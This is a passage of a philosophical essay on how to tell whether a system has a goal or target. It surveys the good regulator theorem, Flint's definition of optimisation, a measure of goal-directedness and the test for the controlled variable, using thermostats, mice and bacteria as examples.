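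The proof starts by supposing that, for some current, an optimal pilot sometimes makes one correction and sometimes another, and lands in different places as a result. He could then make his landings more predictable by making one of these corrections more often and the other less, which contradicts the assumption that he is optimal. All his responses to a given current must therefore lead to the same place, so he would do just as well using only one of them.

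The paper's title overstates its result, as Conant and Ashby admit in the text. If the pilot can correct by 4 metres with either the engine or the rudder, and tosses a coin to decide, he lands as reliably as before, but his action is no longer a function of the current. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex, and their proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators.

The good regulator theorem does not prove that a regulator has a target. It measures success by the entropy of the outcomes, which doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a pilot who always hit the same rock would be a perfect regulator. The model that the theorem requires may also contain no information about the system. If a ferry runs along a chain and the current can't move it, the best mapping from currents to the pilot's actions is to do nothing whatever the current is.

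Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, using a different idea of a model. They start with a "good set" of acceptable combined states of a system and its surroundings. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the system and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. They show that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it. These beliefs must change consistently with what the system senses and always imply that the combined state is acceptable.

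For example, suppose a room gains a degree per hour when the heater is on and loses one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when it reads 18 and off when it reads 22. We can say it believes the room is between 18 and 21 degrees while the heater is on, and between 19 and 22 while it is off. As the room cools, the second belief stays true until the reading reaches 18. The heater then comes on, and we attribute the first belief instead, which is also true.

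A doorstop is also a good regulator by this definition, since it keeps the door open. It has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she gathers clues. Their theorem covers both because it allows models to be more or less trivial.

The observer also chooses the good set. A thermostat that keeps the room between 18 and 22 degrees also keeps it between 10 and 30, and below the boiling point of water. The theorem applies to each of these goals. Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but they accept that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. So we can't use the theorem to decide whether a thermostat, or an animal, has a target of its own.

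### Systems that converge

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system partly by its target. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate. Each step changes the estimate y by −0.001 × 4y(y² − 2). If someone changes y from 1.4 to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate gradually returns to 1.414. Flint says that any starting number will do, which isn't quite right. From −1 the estimate goes to −1.414, and from 100 each step overshoots by more than the last. Even for a program this simple, we have to work out the basin of attraction, the set of starting values from which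 the estimate reaches the target.

This definition avoids the trivial construction. If we nudge one billiard ball while several are bouncing around a table, they will probably come to rest somewhere else, so their actual resting places were not a target. A satellite pushed out of its orbit doesn't return to it either. But a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so would our room with limits of 18 and 25 degrees, if that seven-degree range is small enough compared with its basin. *Defining optimization* calls such attractors "boring" optimisation. If we define agents as a class of optimising systems, every agent has a target, but "target" may mean only a state the system returns to or a permitted region.

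Researchers have also proposed numerical measures for artificial agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better than chance we can predict its choices if we assume that it is trying, with some degree of competence, to maximise a stated utility function. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese or always avoids it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

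The score depends on which utility functions we allow. If one rewards each choice the mouse makes, any mouse with completely fixed habits gets the highest score. An earlier method by Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by giving less weight to complicated utility functions.

Unreachable goals cause another problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that purely behavioural definitions are too permissive, because they could count a stone as craving cheese. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the stone because it can't affect whether it gets any cheese. But by the same rule, a mouse searching a maze with no cheese in it scores zero, and so would the knight looking for the Grail.

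### Testing for a controlled variable

The psychology of perceptual control offers a more direct approach, which William Powers called the test for the controlled variable. We guess which variable a system is controlling, predict how far a disturbance would move it if unopposed, and then apply the disturbance gently. If the variable moves about as far as we predicted, we reject the guess. If it moves much less, we look for the action that cancels the disturbance and check that control fails when we stop the system from sensing the variable.

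The psychologist Richard Marken turned the test into a computer demonstration. In a simple version, three shapes move about on a screen, and the position of each is the position of the volunteer's mouse plus a slow random drift of its own:

xᵢ = m + dᵢ.

A participant secretly chooses one of three drifting shapes on a computer screen and tries to hold it still with a mouse. All three shapes move whenever she moves the mouse, so a film of her hand wouldn't reveal her choice. If she chooses shape A, she must move the mouse to cancel its drift. If each drift has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, her hand movements will have about the same standard deviation, and A will hardly move. Each of the other two shapes moves by the sum of her hand movements and an unrelated drift, so it wanders with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, or √(5² + 5²). The computer identifies her choice by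 finding the shape that moves much less than it would if her hand movements were unrelated to its drift.

The twitching creature fails this test unless its twitches happen to keep something steady. U(h) would still assign it the highest score, so the test makes a distinction that the trivial construction does not.

A positive result doesn't show which variable the volunteer controls. She might be controlling A's position on the screen or its distance from a mark at the edge. We could separate these by moving the mark, but we can't test variables that nobody has thought of. Resistance to a disturbance may also be passive, as in the unheated room that exchanges heat with a neighbour's flat. The last step helps distinguish this from control, because covering a thermostat's sensor stops it from controlling the room's temperature, and the unheated room has no sensor to cover.

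### Disturbing a system inside its limits

A small disturbance can also give a misleading negative result. If a system responds only near its limits, we will find no control in the middle of its range and may conclude that there is none anywhere. We therefore have to test disturbances of several sizes.

We could test the child who keeps a balloon off the floor by using a fan to lift it half a metre while it drifts at chest height. If she prefers a certain height, she should hit it less hard or wait for it to come back down. If she only wants it off the floor, she should ignore the lift and act only when the balloon sinks low enough to worry her. We would also have to push it down near the floor and see her respond, because a child who ignores the lift may just have lost interest in the game.

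If she doesn't respond to the fan, she may still have a preferred height that she defends very weakly. An experiment can show that any correction is below a certain size, but not that it is zero. Poor senses could produce the same result. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, with a thermometer that rounds to the nearest five, will do nothing between 18 and 22, although it has a stored target. A better thermometer would make it correct smaller errors, but wouldn't make a limit-keeper return to the middle of its range.

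### Moving the reference

We can test whether something is a stored reference by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour follows, as it does with the heated room's dial and the scratch on the modified governor. Flint calls a similar property retargetability. A small change to a robot's memory can make it move a vase to a different place, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different spot in its valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean changing the genes in all of its cells.

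The result can still mislead us about which part stores the reference. In the room with integral control, the warm lamp beside the thermostat had the same effect on the temperature as turning down the dial by 3 degrees. The controller responds only to the difference between the dial setting and the sensor's signal, so we can't determine from the room's temperature whether we added the lamp or turned the dial. We can determine it from the sensor's signal, which returns to its old value after we add the lamp but settles at a new one after we turn the dial.

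This test also doesn't, by itself, distinguish a target from a stored limit. If we lower the bottom limit of the limit-keeping room from 18 degrees to 16, the room will settle two degrees lower in January, as it would if we had lowered a set point. On a mild day in June, the change would make no difference. To tell the two apart, we have to move the suspected reference both when the system is at the edge of its range and when it is well inside.

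### Useful descriptions and real goals

These tests may reveal which systems have goals, or only when it is useful to talk about goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and expect it to act sensibly in light of them. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can use this stance to predict that it will take an undefended queen.

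On Dennett's view, the success of such predictions justifies us in speaking of goals, so some attributions are better than others. The twitching creature's utility function predicts nothing, so it gives us no reason to take the intentional stance. Dennett can also distinguish the summer house from the heated room, because "it wants to be at 18.5 degrees" stops predicting the summer house's temperature as soon as the weather changes.

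A realist about goals treats successful prediction only as evidence of something further, such as a stored reference that causes the system's behaviour. The disagreement matters most when several descriptions work. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) considers a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze. Hallgren says a control theorist sees feedback toward set points, a computer scientist sees an optimisation procedure without real agency, a developmental biologist sees goals, and a cognitive scientist denies that it is an agent. Hallgren concludes that talk of agency compresses behaviour in ways that suit different purposes, rather than discovering an inherent property.

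But he also says that these descriptions lead to different predictions, for instance about how the organism will respond to unfamiliar problems. When the predictions differ, we can test them by experiment, and our purposes don't decide the result. Hallgren's conclusion is more plausible for descriptions that make the same predictions about everything we could observe. A realist would add that we can sometimes look inside the organism, as biologists did with the receptors of *E. coli*.

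Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, avoid part of this dispute by asking whether a biological system is a candidate for having goals and, separately, whether talking about goals helps to explain what we want to explain.

To answer the first, they imagine removing the system and putting it back at a random place in its normal environment. To pass, it should be able to keep itself going and, where this applies, reproduce. A bacterium usually can, and so can most animals and a whole hive of bees. A heart can't unless a surgeon reconnects it, and a human gene placed at random in the nucleus generally won't get copied. They admit that the choice of normal environment is partly arbitrary. Some stretches of DNA, for example, can copy themselves around the genome only if other stretches supply the necessary proteins, so whether they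 pass depends on what else is in the cell.

The two questions can have different answers, as some of Bourrat and Barron's examples show.

| | Explanation by mechanism | Explanation by goals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for goals | How a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |
| Not a candidate | How a biochemical pathway works | A gene tries to spread copies of itself |

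Saying that the heart is for pumping blood replaces a book's worth of fluid mechanics and cell biology, even though the heart isn't a candidate for agency. Talk of goals can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers control her. A useful description doesn't turn a gene into an agent, so the fact that we can describe something as pursuing a target shows at most that the description is useful.

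Passing the relocation test doesn't show that a system has a goal either. Bourrat and Barron chose it partly to avoid having to decide whether organisms represent goals. They also consider only survival and reproduction, and set aside narrower goals such as catching a particular gazelle. A bacterium can therefore be a candidate for agency before we know whether it stores any target, and we would still have to disturb it to find out.
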